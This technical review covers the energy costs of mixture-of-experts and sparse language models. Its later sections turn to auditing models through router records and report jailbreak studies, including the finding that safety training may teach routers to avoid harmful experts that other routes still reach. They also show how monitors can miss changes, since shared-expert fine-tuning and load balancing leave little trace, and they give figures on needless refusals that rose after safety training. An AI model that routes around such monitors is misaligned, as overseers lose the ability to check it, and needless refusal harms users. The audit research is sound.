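In January 2026, Chung and colleagues published measurements of 46 models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, running the kind of software that commercial services use. On a set of difficult science questions, the dense Qwen3-32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen3-30B-A3B, with each model in the setting that used the least energy. Qwen3-30B-A3B's energy saving is large, but much smaller than its tenfold cut in active parameters.

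The formula for N_active and the measured expert counts suggest why. This table shows how many weights each model reads per step.

| Tokens in batch | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Dense 32B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 billion | 32 billion | 9.7 |
| 16 | 12.7 billion | 32 billion | 2.5 |
| 64 | 18.9 billion | 32 billion | 1.7 |
| Enough to use every expert | 30.5 billion | 32 billion | 1.05 |

The expert model does about ten times less arithmetic at any batch size, but its advantage in reading weights almost disappears in large batches. A 3.56-fold saving lies between the two. Both models must also read the KV cache, which holds the keys and values that attention has stored for earlier tokens. Each request has its own cache, so batching doesn't spread the energy of reading it across requests, and using experts doesn't reduce that energy.

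The larger Qwen3-235B-A22B used more energy per token than the dense 32B, even though it has only 22 billion active parameters. At 2 bytes each, its 235 billion weights take up 470 gigabytes. A B200 chip holds 180, so the model needs at least three chips to store its weights, while the dense model's weights fit on one. In the B200 tests, adding chips without changing the batch size always raised the energy per token, partly because the chips exchange data. Chung and colleagues expect that a dense model with 235 billion parameters would use far more energy per token than either model, though they didn't test one.

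Extra chips can also save energy if they allow larger batches. One H100 could run the expert model GPT-OSS 120B with at most 64 requests at a time. Two could handle 2,048, which cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%. In some cases in the study, larger batches reduced energy per token by a factor of three to five, as much as switching from the dense 32B to the expert model did.

The measurements cover only the processors, which the study says account for 50–70% of a data centre's energy. Figures in joules from different studies also aren't directly comparable, as Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, show. They split the energy of a batch into a fixed part, mainly for processing the prompts, and a part that grows with the length of the answers:

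E = E_fixed + T · E_step

In one test, a small dense model received 16 prompts of about 4,000 tokens each. Generating 10 tokens per prompt took 1,190 joules in total, and generating 512 took 5,930 joules on the same chip. Each extra step, which added one token to every answer, therefore used about 9.4 joules, and the fixed part, which did not depend on answer length, was about 1,100 joules. Energy per generated token was 7.46 joules for the short answers and 0.72 for the long ones. Mixture-of-experts models used more fixed energy than dense models when few requests ran together, but batching narrowed the gap.

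### An expert model on a small device

A phone or small computer usually has just one request to process. According to the formula, this should suit an expert model, because it reads only the experts its one token needs. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. They compressed every model to about 4 bits per weight.

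| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Joules per token | Tokens per second | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion | 0.45 | 33.4 | 11.3 W |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.56 | 24.6 | 11.3 W |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 billion | 2.0 billion | 0.93 | 15.4 | 11.7 W |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion | 0.96 | 22.9 | 8.5 W |

OLMoE used 2.1 times as much energy per token as Llama, which has a similar number of active parameters. Alfarizy and colleagues conclude that energy use on such devices depends on total parameters rather than active ones.

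The data don't fit that conclusion well. OLMoE has almost seven times as many total parameters as Llama but used only about twice the energy. It has more than three times as many parameters as Gemma but used about the same amount of energy.

OLMoE also seems to have used much of its energy on something other than generating tokens. At 8.5 watts and 22.9 tokens per second, generation should take about 0.37 joules per token, and even at the model's peak power of 11 watts it would take only 0.48. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.34 at average power, much closer to its reported 0.45. OLMoE's extra energy use could come from processing prompts or from a shortage of memory. The model filled all 8 gigabytes, and the system had to compress some of its data to make room. Routing is an unlikely cause, since it took less than 9% of the time spent in the expert layers.

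On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, OLMoE generated tokens only about 10% more slowly than Llama, compared with 31% on the Jetson. Alfarizy and colleagues did not measure energy on the laptop. They tested only one expert model and no dense model with 7 billion parameters. A dense model of that size would probably have had trouble fitting in memory too. The clearest lesson from the Jetson is that an expert model can lose its advantage when its unused experts barely fit in memory.

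### The case for dense models at long context

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), who work at the chip maker AMD, argue in *The qs Inequality* that expert models are often at a disadvantage in data centres too. They think the fair comparison is with a dense model of equal quality, which they assume needs q times as many parameters as the expert model has active.

Once a batch is large enough to use every expert, the expert model reads N_experts feed-forward weights per step, and a dense model of equal quality reads q · N_experts / s. The dense model therefore reads fewer weights whenever q is smaller than s. (The paper uses s for the inverse ratio, so its condition is qs < 1.) DeepSeek-V3 runs 8 of 256 experts, so s is 32. If q is 5, DeepSeek-V3 reads 32/5 = 6.4 times as many feed-forward weights as its dense equivalent.

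A long context makes this worse because each request's KV cache grows with the length of the text, so fewer requests fit in memory. The idle experts also take up memory that could hold more requests. For a context of 128,000 tokens on 64 chips, the paper's calculated maximum batch is 244 requests for DeepSeek-V3 and 267 for the dense model. Each read of an expert's weights then serves about 8 tokens, while each read of the dense model's weights serves 267. The dense model's predicted throughput is 4.5 times that of DeepSeek-V3.

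At 1,000 tokens, the predicted advantage is limited to 2.1 because batches are so large that expert models spend most of their time sending tokens between chips. At 16 million tokens, only one request fits at a time, and the advantage disappears.

Expert models read fewer weights than comparable dense models when batches are small. With s = 32 and q = 5, the formula for experts read shows this advantage ending between 5 and 6 tokens per batch. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena say that batches shrink this far only at extreme context lengths, but a private server with few users could have batches this small at any length.

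These results come from a cost model, not from measurements, and they concern throughput rather than energy. They also depend on q, which the paper estimates from the prediction losses of models published in 2022:

q = (L_dense / L_expert)^(1/0.076)

In one pair, the dense model had a loss of 2.34 and the expert model 2.12, which gives a q of 3.7. Another pair gives 5.3. Because the exponent is about 13, small differences in loss change q substantially. If the expert model in the first pair had a loss of 2.17 instead of 2.12, q would have been 2.7. These models ran one expert of 128, and the estimate may not apply to current designs that run eight.

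The dense models in the comparison are also smaller than the stated "five times the active parameters." The paper estimates active parameters by multiplying a model's total parameters by its share of active experts, as if all its parameters were in experts. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, this gives a dense model of 5 · (8/128) · 235 ≈ 73 billion parameters, only 3.3 times the 22 billion that are active.

Chung and colleagues' measurements provide a rough check for this model. An 8-bit version used about 0.4 joules per token on four B200 chips. The dense 32B used 0.31 joules on the same task, at 16-bit precision on one chip. If energy grows in proportion to size, a dense model with 73 billion parameters would use about 0.7 joules. The difference in precision favours the expert model, but 8-bit weights typically saved only about 11% in the study's other comparisons at large batch sizes. So with answers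 averaging about 7,000 tokens, the expert model probably uses less energy than the dense model it is supposed to match. The measurements don't extend to contexts of 128,000 tokens, where the paper's argument is stronger.

### Three dense models to compare with

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing expert models with different dense models. A dense model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy as Qwen3-30B-A3B. If a dense model's energy use is proportional to its size, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about as much energy as a dense model with 32/3.56 ≈ 9 billion parameters. This figure can be used to estimate how it compares with dense models of other sizes.

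| Dense model with equal... | Parameters | Energy of the expert model relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 0.28 times (measured) |
| Active parameters | 3.3 billion | about 2.7 times (estimated) |
| Quality, if q = 5 | 9.5 to 16.5 billion | about 0.5 to 0.9 times (estimated) |

The equal-quality figure is a range because q can be applied either to the share of active experts, as Adhinarayanan and Jayasena do, or to the full number of active parameters. If q is 3 instead of 5, the range becomes 0.9 to 1.6 times, and the expert model may use more energy than a dense model of equal quality. Small dense models probably use more energy than they would if energy scaled in proportion to size, since some energy use doesn't shrink with the model. Accounting for this would make the expert model compare better in the lower two rows.

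Comparing models with equal total parameters is useful for an operator with a fixed amount of memory. Comparing models with equal active parameters measures the energy used to store and choose among experts, but the models differ in ability because the extra experts usually improve predictions. The claim that segmented computation saves energy should be tested on models of equal quality, since anyone can save energy by running a smaller and worse model. This comparison has the weakest evidence. The estimates here suggest that an expert model uses between about half and one and a half times the energy of a dense model of equal quality, and only measurements on dense and expert models with matching scores could narrow that range.

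### The cost of training

Training an expert model takes about 6 · N_active · D operations, where D is the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 instead of 2 because training also calculates how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the predictions. Training processes many thousands of tokens together, so the energy used to read each expert's weights is spread over many tokens. The saving in arithmetic should therefore translate into energy savings more fully during training than during text generation.

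Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared models with the same total number of parameters. At about 2 billion parameters, an expert model that used 20% of them per token had a text-prediction error 0.0064 bits per character lower than that of a dense model trained with equal compute. A dense model trained with 1.8 times as much compute had an error 0.0049 lower than the expert model's. If the dense model's error falls steadily between these two points, it would need about 1.4 times the expert model's compute to match it.

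The saving was larger at 7 billion parameters. On 12 of the 16 benchmarks with individually listed scores, the expert model scored higher than a dense model trained with 1.9 times as much compute.

The saving requires more training data. With equal compute, the 2-billion-parameter expert model needed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model. Li and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter expert model by repeating a smaller set of text, equal in size to what a dense model would use. That expert model beat the dense model that used 1.9 times as much compute on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks. Developers who are short of good text may therefore not get the full saving.

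In these experiments, Li and colleagues kept total parameters fixed, so using a smaller share left fewer parameters to process each token. Using 20% of the parameters was best, and models that used less than 10% did worse than dense ones. This need not conflict with *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which finds that the training advantage of expert models grows as the share of active parameters falls and as the compute budget rises. A developer with enough memory can lower the share by adding experts while keeping the number of active parameters the same. This makes training more efficient, but the model then has more weights to store and read each time it runs.

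All these comparisons count operations, not joules. Li and colleagues note that expert models typically use hardware less efficiently during training, because the work is split into smaller pieces and spread unevenly over chips. They therefore included a dense model with nearly twice the compute.

The energy saved in training may also be small compared with the energy a model uses afterwards. Masthan Ali and colleagues cite a report by Amazon Web Services that attributes nearly 90% of a model's lifetime energy to running it. If that is typical, halving the training energy would save about 5% of the total, while cutting the energy per token by 10% would save about 9%.

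## Energy savings from inactive neurons and zero weights

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by letting the chip skip whole experts. Individual inactive neurons and zero weights are harder to exploit. A chip takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, and it has usually already fetched the weight from memory. A zero saves energy only if the software or the chip can skip it, and if skipping it uses less energy than the multiplication it avoids.

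According to *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (2026), most programs for sparse networks apply a mask of ones and zeros to the weights and then run the ordinary dense calculation. They don't skip the zero weights, so they save almost nothing.

### Scattered zeros and zeros in blocks

Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units called Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues put an Nvidia H100's speed at about 989 trillion operations per second on Tensor Cores and about 60 trillion on its other units, which can handle numbers one at a time. A program that uses the slower units to skip zeros must therefore avoid about 94% of the work to match the Tensor Cores' speed. In practice, they found the slower units worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

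Tensor Cores could in principle skip blocks that contain only zeros, but scattered zeros leave few such blocks. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, at random positions, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights, and practically no block is empty. Packed together, the same nonzero weights would fill one block in a thousand, and the chip could skip the other 999. Mixture-of-experts models get their savings from this kind of arrangement.

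Recent Nvidia chips also support a compromise in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This can at most double the speed, even when far more weights are zero, and Gao and colleagues usually measured a smaller speedup. A chip designed for scattered nonzero weights would need wiring that could carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, which would take up space that a dense chip uses for more arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore expect new hardware to give only limited help to sparse models that now need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of dense ones.

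Inactive neurons are easier to skip than scattered zero weights. Richter, Lin and colleagues explain in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) that if a neuron's activation is zero, its whole column of output weights has no effect on the result. But software for graphics chips usually stores weights in an order that suits dense multiplication, and rearranging them takes extra work.

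Processing tokens in batches reduces the saving further, because different tokens use different neurons and the chip has to load the weights of every neuron that any token in the batch uses (*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, 2026). If each token uses 10% of the neurons, independently of the others, 16 tokens together use about 81% of them and 64 tokens use almost all.

### What the readable layer costs

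In the Sparse Transformer, most of the computation happens before the program identifies which neurons to skip. In the main model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, with d = 256 numbers per token, the program must calculate all 32d = 8,192 sums in a layer to find the eight largest. We can estimate the amount of computation by using the layer sizes to count multiplications per token.

| Feed-forward layer | Input weights | Output weights | Total |
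|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, at most 8 of 8,192 neurons active | 32d² = 2,097,152 | 8d = 2,048 | 2,099,200 |
| Dense with equal loss, 1,024 neurons | 4d² = 262,144 | 4d² = 262,144 | 524,288 |

By this estimate, the readable layer needs about four times as many multiplications as the dense one, even though only 0.1% of its neurons are active. The estimate also assumes that the program skips the output weights of inactive neurons. If it multiplies them anyway, the total rises to 64d², eight times that of the dense layer. Attention needs about 4d² multiplications per layer in both models, not counting the comparisons between tokens. With attention included, the readable model needs about three times as many multiplications per layer as the dense one (36d² against 12d²).

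The count leaves out the search for the largest sums, which can be slow. Gao and colleagues, whose models use a similar selection step, found that this step took a significant share of the running time. Searching for a suitable cutoff was much faster than sorting.

### Predicting which neurons will fire

If the program had a list of the eight active neurons in advance, the sparse layer would need only 2 · 8 · 256 = 4,096 multiplications, less than 1% of the dense layer's total. Some systems therefore use a smaller calculation to predict which neurons will be active. An early example is Deja Vu, a 2023 system for language models with ReLU.

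A predictor for the Sparse Transformer could, for example, compress the token's 256 numbers to 16 and use those to give each neuron a rough score. This would take 16 · (256 + 8,192) = 135,168 multiplications. Calculating exact sums for the 64 highest-scoring neurons and using the best eight would bring the total to 153,600, about 29% of the multiplications in the dense layer. A more detailed predictor would make fewer mistakes but need more multiplications, and keeping 60 numbers instead of 16 would eliminate the saving.

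Missing an active neuron is a worse mistake for the predictor than including an inactive one. In the four-neuron ReLU layer used earlier, A and D fire and the output is (6, 5). If the predictor wrongly includes B, the program does a few unnecessary multiplications, but B's activation is still zero and the output doesn't change. If the predictor misses D, the output becomes (3, 6). A cautious designer would therefore let the predictor select more neurons than the layer needs.

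Misses also add up over layers. Suppose a predictor identifies each active neuron with a probability of 99%, independently of the rest. With eight active neurons in each of five layers, the chance of identifying all 40 is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about a third of tokens lose at least one neuron. The effect on accuracy depends on how much the missed neurons contribute. An inspector would also have to examine the model with its predictor running, because the predictor might skip a neuron in a circuit found in the full model.

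Designers can also make the gate smaller. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* reports tests on a model with about 5.8 billion parameters, in which feed-forward layers with a standard gate and 90% of neurons inactive ran 2.06 times as fast as dense ones on a graphics chip. The standard gate needs a third of the layer's multiplications and has to run in full, so even skipping all other multiplications for inactive neurons would leave 1/3 + 0.1 · 2/3 = 40% of the work, which limits the speedup to 2.5. With a smaller gate, the measured speedup was 3.31.

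### Energy measured with 99% of neurons inactive

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI and Nvidia measured energy use as well as speed. They trained models with ReLU and a small penalty on activations, then wrote software that skips inactive neurons on H100 chips. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an average token activated fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer.

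With over 99% of neurons inactive, the energy per token fell by only 12% to 17%. It fell from 1.63 to 1.43 millijoules in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and from 7.85 to 6.51 millijoules in the largest (2 billion). Average benchmark scores changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The energy figures are for processing existing text in large batches, so they aren't comparable with the joules per generated token in the previous section.

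Skipping inactive neurons leaves much of the computation in place, because the gate and attention still run in full. If feed-forward layers account for two thirds of a model's arithmetic, and the gate for a third of that, skipping everything else in those layers would save 2/3 · 2/3 ≈ 44% of the model's arithmetic. The measured saving is well below this, partly because reading weights from scattered places is slower than reading them in order. Nvidia also makes the chips, so an independent replication would be useful.

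Inactive neurons can also save memory during training, because the software doesn't have to store their zeros. *BitSparse* aims to save memory this way. In tests by Cetin and colleagues, the 2-billion-parameter model trained 21.9% faster, partly because of larger batches, but the smallest model trained 1.5% slower.

The number of active neurons varied with the text. Fragments of web addresses activated few neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. An inspector could use this count as a rough sign of where a model does more computation, but it doesn't show what any neuron represents.

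### Unused neurons inside experts

In May 2026, Park and colleagues looked for a similar saving in trained mixture-of-experts models of up to 400 billion parameters, without retraining them. They could silence between 26.5% and 90.8% of the neurons in the active experts while keeping 95% of the average benchmark score. The five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, on which guessing earns part of the score, so losing 5% of the score means losing more than 5% of the model's gain over guessing. Such tests also don't show whether small errors would build up over a long answer.

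In models with shared experts, which run on every token, neurons in those experts mattered more than neurons in the experts the router chose. In the two largest Qwen3.5 models, keeping every shared neuron on and fewer than 2% of the neurons in the chosen experts was enough to stay above the 95% threshold.

Park and colleagues then added neuron skipping to vLLM, a program that companies use to run language models. This table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on an AMD chip, with 128 tokens in a batch. The times are for a single expert layer.

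| Target share of inactive neurons | Average benchmark score | Time | Speed relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 70.9% | 0.354 ms | 1 |
| 60% | 68.2% | 0.383 ms | 0.92 |
| 70% | 67.6% | 0.315 ms | 1.12 |
| 80% | 67.7% | 0.249 ms | 1.42 |
| 85% | 67.5% | 0.229 ms | 1.55 |
| 87% | 65.7% | 0.197 ms | 1.8 |

At 60%, skipping inactive neurons made the layer slower, because finding and collecting the active ones took more time than the skipping saved. The best result was a 2.5-fold speedup for a larger model on a consumer graphics card. For very large batches, the dense calculation is faster, so the software switches back to it.

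The whole model ran at most 1.2 times as fast, because the expert layers take only about 45% of the total time. If they run 1.6 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.55 + 0.45/1.6 = 83% of what it was. Even if they took no time, the model would run only 1.8 times as fast.

These are measurements of speed, not energy. A faster run often uses less energy, but the chip's power draw can also change. Masthan Ali and colleagues excluded several studies from their review of research on energy-efficient language models because those studies claimed better efficiency without measuring energy.

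The method also provides no evidence about readability, because it ranks neurons only by the size of their activations. A neuron that fires strongly on both medical text and web addresses would stay active on both. Silencing weakly activated neurons does leave an inspector with fewer to examine. For each token, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B runs 4,096 neurons in its chosen experts, and the 85% setting leaves about 250 of them active, though any of those could still be polysemantic.

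### Chips that respond only to activity

Event-driven, or neuromorphic, chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 have many small cores that keep their weights close to their arithmetic units. A neuron sends a message only when its output isn't zero, so an inactive neuron triggers no multiplications in the neurons it connects to and no traffic between cores or chips.

Richter and colleagues studied MMFreeLM, a 370-million-parameter language model designed for such hardware. It uses a running summary of fixed size instead of attention, and its weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. On 24 Loihi 2 chips, the ordinary version used 405 millijoules per generated token. On a small Nvidia Jetson computer, two transformers with 400 and 500 million parameters used between 719 and 912 millijoules per token.

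Richter and colleagues take the Loihi figure from measurements in a 2025 study by Abreu and colleagues. The measurements aren't independent, because all four of the study's researchers also helped develop the model. Nor is the figure evidence that sparsity saves energy. Only about 10% of the multiplications in this version involved a zero activation, so most of the roughly twofold advantage must come from other differences, such as the simpler weights, the lack of attention or the design of the chip.

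Which chip uses less energy also depends on the length of the prompt. When reading a 500-token prompt, MMFreeLM used 3.7 millijoules per token on Loihi 2, an event-driven chip, and 6.1 on an H100, a dense chip. With 8,000 tokens, it still used 3.7 on Loihi 2 but only 1.4 on the H100, which then had enough work to do in parallel.

Richter and colleagues then trained a sparser version. Their method sets every activation between −Δ and Δ to zero, where Δ is a threshold the model learns separately for each grid of weights. They do this throughout the model because zeros in only one part of it remove few multiplications. When they used ReLU instead, 88% of the inputs to the last grid in each feed-forward layer were zero, but this removed only 24% of the model's multiplications. Their sparsest version with thresholds removed 80%.

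They estimated its speed with the formula

f_sparse = f_dense · 1/(0.8 + 0.2ρ) · 1/r

Here f is the number of tokens per second, r is the share of multiplications that remain, and ρ is the share of nonzero values sent between chips. With r = 0.20 and ρ = 0.67, the model should run 5.4 times as fast. The chips' power stays roughly constant, so the energy per token should fall by the same factor, to 75 millijoules. Richter and colleagues did not run this version on the chips. It averaged 39.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.9% for the original.

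### The comparison with the brain

The forum post *Sparse Efficiency vs. Superposition* compares a brain's energy use over 28 years with that of an AI training run. The brain figure covers everything the brain does in that time, including seeing, moving and sleeping, but excludes the energy used by the rest of the body and by the evolution that shaped the brain. The training figure covers a single process whose result people can copy and use many times.

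Measuring energy per word can reverse the comparison. At 20 watts, the brain of a person speaking 150 words a minute uses 8 joules per word. The dense 32-billion-parameter model that Chung and colleagues tested used 0.31 joules per token, and most words are one or two tokens. This comparison is also unfair, because a brain does much more than produce words, and the model's figure excludes the energy used in training and by much of the data centre.

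Even a fair comparison of totals wouldn't show that sparsity causes the difference. Brains and computer chips are made of different materials, and they store and move information differently. People also learn language from far fewer words than models do. Suppose that only 1% of a brain's neurons were active at any moment and that silent neurons used no energy. Sparsity would then explain a factor of 100, leaving another factor of 100 in the post's figure of 10,000. Real neurons need energy to stay alive even when silent, so sparsity would explain a smaller factor.

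To isolate the effect of sparsity, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the hardware and task the same. Cetin and colleagues came close to this on ordinary chips and found a saving of at most 17%. For an event-driven chip, the only comparable figure here is the 5.4-fold improvement that Richter and colleagues projected.

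## Router records as evidence in a safety audit

When a router picks a few experts for each token, its choices are information that a dense model doesn't produce. The software needs these choices to run the experts, so it can save them for every token and layer with almost no overhead.

Qwen3-30B-A3B routes each token to 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, so a 1,000-token answer involves 1,000 · 48 · 8 = 384,000 choices. An expert's number fits in one byte. The table compares the size of a record of these choices with that of fuller records, assuming two bytes for each value that isn't an expert's number.

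| What the auditor saves | Numbers per token | Size for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | 384 | 0.38 MB |
| Chosen experts and their routing weights | 768 | 1.15 MB |
| All router scores | 6,144 | 12.3 MB |
| The token's full vector at every layer | 98,304 | 197 MB |

An operator should save the record while the model answers, since a later replay may activate different experts under batching rules such as OEA.

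Even the smallest router record contains some information about what a model is doing. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) had GPT-5.5 label passages of Qwen3-30B-A3B's written reasoning as one of six activities, such as planning, recalling a fact or checking earlier work. They then used a linear probe to predict the label from how often each expert ran in four layers. The probe's F1 score, averaged over the six labels, was 0.70 on new answers from the same dataset and 0.56 on other subjects. Always guessing the most common label scored 0.10.

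### Comparing expert use on two sets of prompts

An auditor looking for experts involved in a behaviour can run the model on prompts with and without that behaviour and calculate, for each expert e,

Δ_e = P(e runs | set A) − P(e runs | set B)

Each probability is the share of tokens on which the expert runs. The counts in this example are invented and describe one expert in a layer that runs 8 of its 128 experts for each token, so an average expert runs on 6.25% of tokens.

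| Prompts | Tokens | Tokens on which the expert ran | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 5,000 | 900 | 18% |
| 100 harmless requests | 5,000 | 400 | 8% |
| The 10 harmful requests about chemistry | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| The other 90 harmful requests | 4,500 | 420 | 9.3% |
| 10 chemistry homework questions, added later | 500 | 470 | 94% |

The first two rows give Δ = 10 percentage points. If tokens were independent, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, so chance seems unlikely to explain the difference. But more than half of the expert's activity on harmful requests comes from ten prompts about chemistry, and without them the difference shrinks to 1.3 points. The homework questions confirm that the expert responds to chemistry, so an alarm based on it would mostly flag students.

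The same error occurs in real detectors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe on the ordinary activations of an early layer. The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.64, but it separated two harmless collections of text with an AUC of 0.87, so it was largely detecting topic. An auditor can check for this by also testing the probe on two harmless sets, and can reduce it by pairing harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject.

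Testing many experts also produces false positives. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, so testing each one at the usual 5% level would produce about 307 apparent differences even if the two sets didn't differ. *SAFEx* (2025) addresses this by drawing several samples of prompts and keeping only the experts that rank near the top in every sample. This removes chance differences, but it would still keep the chemistry expert if every sample contained chemistry. Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels to see how much agreement to expect by chance. The ten experts most associated with an activity in one dataset had an overlap score of 0.51 with the ten from another, compared with 0.20 after shuffling (identical lists score 1).

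Router records can differ only slightly between harmful and harmless prompts. Siddiky (2026) found in a course project, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, that Mixtral-8x7B used mostly the same experts for both. With only ten prompts in each group, Siddiky could easily have missed moderate differences or mistaken differences in topic for differences in intent.

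### What the record leaves out

A chosen expert may contribute little, so an auditor can also measure the length of the expert's weighted output, as Herbst and colleagues did. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, calculating this length takes about 2,000 multiplications per chosen expert, compared with 4.7 million to run the expert. An expert that contributes a lot may still have nothing to do with the behaviour under investigation.

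To find out whether an expert causes a behaviour, the auditor has to intervene. Wang and colleagues changed router scores to switch on or off selected experts associated with planning, checking or restating. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, answers shortened by a median of 30%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. The same changes to random experts made answers longer in 14 of the 16 cases. But the researchers had chosen their experts partly by trying candidates on separate practice questions, and they didn't select the random sets this way. The experiment shows that the chosen experts affect the length of answers, but not that a difference in expert use would have been enough to find them.

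Siddiky suppressed five experts that ran more often on harmless prompts, and refusals of 100 harmful prompts fell from 24 to 14. When five experts chosen by another method were suppressed, refusals fell from 34 to 22. The unmodified model's refusals differed by 10 between the two tests, as much as they fell in the first test, and the study did not test random experts for comparison. Suppressing an expert through the router also makes another expert run in its place, so such tests measure the difference between the two experts. Setting the expert's output to zero avoids this.

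Router records omit much of the model's computation. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 45% of the weights used for each token lie outside the experts, including all of attention. If attention carries a dangerous instruction from one part of a prompt to another, the record can show this transfer only through its effects on later routing.

Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token and so never appear as a choice. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) list recent DeepSeek models, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 as examples in *SEAL*. In four models, they found that safety-related neurons were 63% to 89% as common in shared experts as in other experts. They then trained small additions to the shared experts alone, equal to at most 0.25% of a model's parameters. This cut the success rate of attacks by up to 60%, while average scores on five benchmarks fell by at most 1.4%. The training left the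 router's weights unchanged, so an auditor who compared only expert choices before and after might see little sign of a large change in safety.

Load balancing can also hide a behaviour. Suppose a behaviour occurs on 25% of tokens. An expert that handled all of them would run four times as often as the average expert, so the penalty for uneven use would push training to spread those tokens across several experts. A difference of 20 percentage points in one expert could then become differences of 5 points in four experts, each easier to miss. The penalty has less effect on rare behaviours because they barely change how often each expert runs.

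### Safety training that controls the router

Auditors can also use router records to check how safety training works. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting all its weights. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that in an expert model this can teach the router to avoid the experts that produce harmful answers, without changing those experts. A prompt that reaches those experts by another route could still get a harmful answer.

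Their method, RASA, starts with pairs of prompts. One is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the other is a jailbreak, a version of the same request reworded so that the model answers it. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. It calculates Δ for every expert, selects those that run more often on the jailbreaks (about 10% to 15% of each layer), and trains only these to refuse, with the router fixed.
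2. It fixes the experts and trains the router to treat jailbreaks like the requests the model already refuses, by bringing the average routing probabilities for the two sets closer together.

Liang and colleagues tested RASA on OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. This table gives results for the first two after training on three kinds of jailbreak. MMLU consists of exam questions and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

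| Model | Safe responses to jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 10–47% | 17% | 38% | 62% |
| OLMoE, RASA | 98–100% | 24% | 42% | 71% |
| Qwen3, original | 4–9% | 5% | 74% | 94% |
| Qwen3, RASA | 100% | 24% | 81% | 92% |

The models kept their general ability. Liang and colleagues don't claim that the higher scores reflect real improvement, since the training included no general material. The main drawback is needless refusals, which rose almost fivefold in Qwen3. These were measured with harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use. Mixtral gave safe responses to at least 97% of jailbreaks, and its MMLU and GSM8K scores changed by no more than 2 points. Protection was weaker against attackers who adapted over several turns of conversation. OLMoE gave safe responses to only about half of these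 attacks, even with an extended version of the method.

To test their claim about avoidance, the researchers recorded which experts the original OLMoE used on jailbreaks, then forced the retrained models to use the same experts while reading the prompts. After ordinary training of all weights, safe responses fell from at least 99% to between 54% and 61%. With RASA, they fell only from 100% to between 94% and 96%. But RASA had changed the routing much less, so restoring it was a milder test. Some of the other model's drop may also have come from combining retrained experts with routing they hadn't trained with. Still, an auditor with a model's weights from before and after safety training could run this test, and a large drop would be a warning that the model's safety depends on which experts it uses.

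The evidence that Δ identifies the right experts is weaker. Returning the selected experts to their original weights cut safe responses from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to random experts cut them only to 92%. But RASA had never trained most of the random experts, so restoring those changed nothing. Training random experts from the start gives a more informative comparison. In OLMoE, the resulting models resisted the jailbreaks used in training as well as RASA's did, but their rate of needless refusals was 22 to 72 percentage points higher. Selecting experts by Δ therefore seems to make the training more precise, but these results don't show that harmful behaviour exists only in the selected experts.

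Whether safety behaviour looks concentrated also depends on how researchers select the experts. When Liang and colleagues selected OLMoE's experts separately for each small batch of prompts, 86% to 96% of those selected were in the first four of 16 layers. When they averaged Δ over all batches first, the top experts were spread almost evenly over the layers. Use of the early experts varied more between batches, which put them at the top of the rankings for individual batches. A behaviour that really is concentrated in a few experts may be easier for an auditor to find, but also easier for someone else to damage.

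Designers can instead assign safety roles to experts in advance. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a model with experts for categories such as national security and sexual content, and a router trained only on safe and informative responses. Those two experts were active on several other categories, so an auditor couldn't infer a prompt's subject from the name of the expert that ran.

### Monitors that read router scores

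A monitor can use the router's scores while a model is running. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, built one for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which accepts images as well as text. The monitor feeds all 128 scores from each of the 48 layers, taken at the last token of the prompt, to a linear classifier that labels the request safe or unsafe. With one weight per score and a constant, the classifier has only 6,145 parameters.

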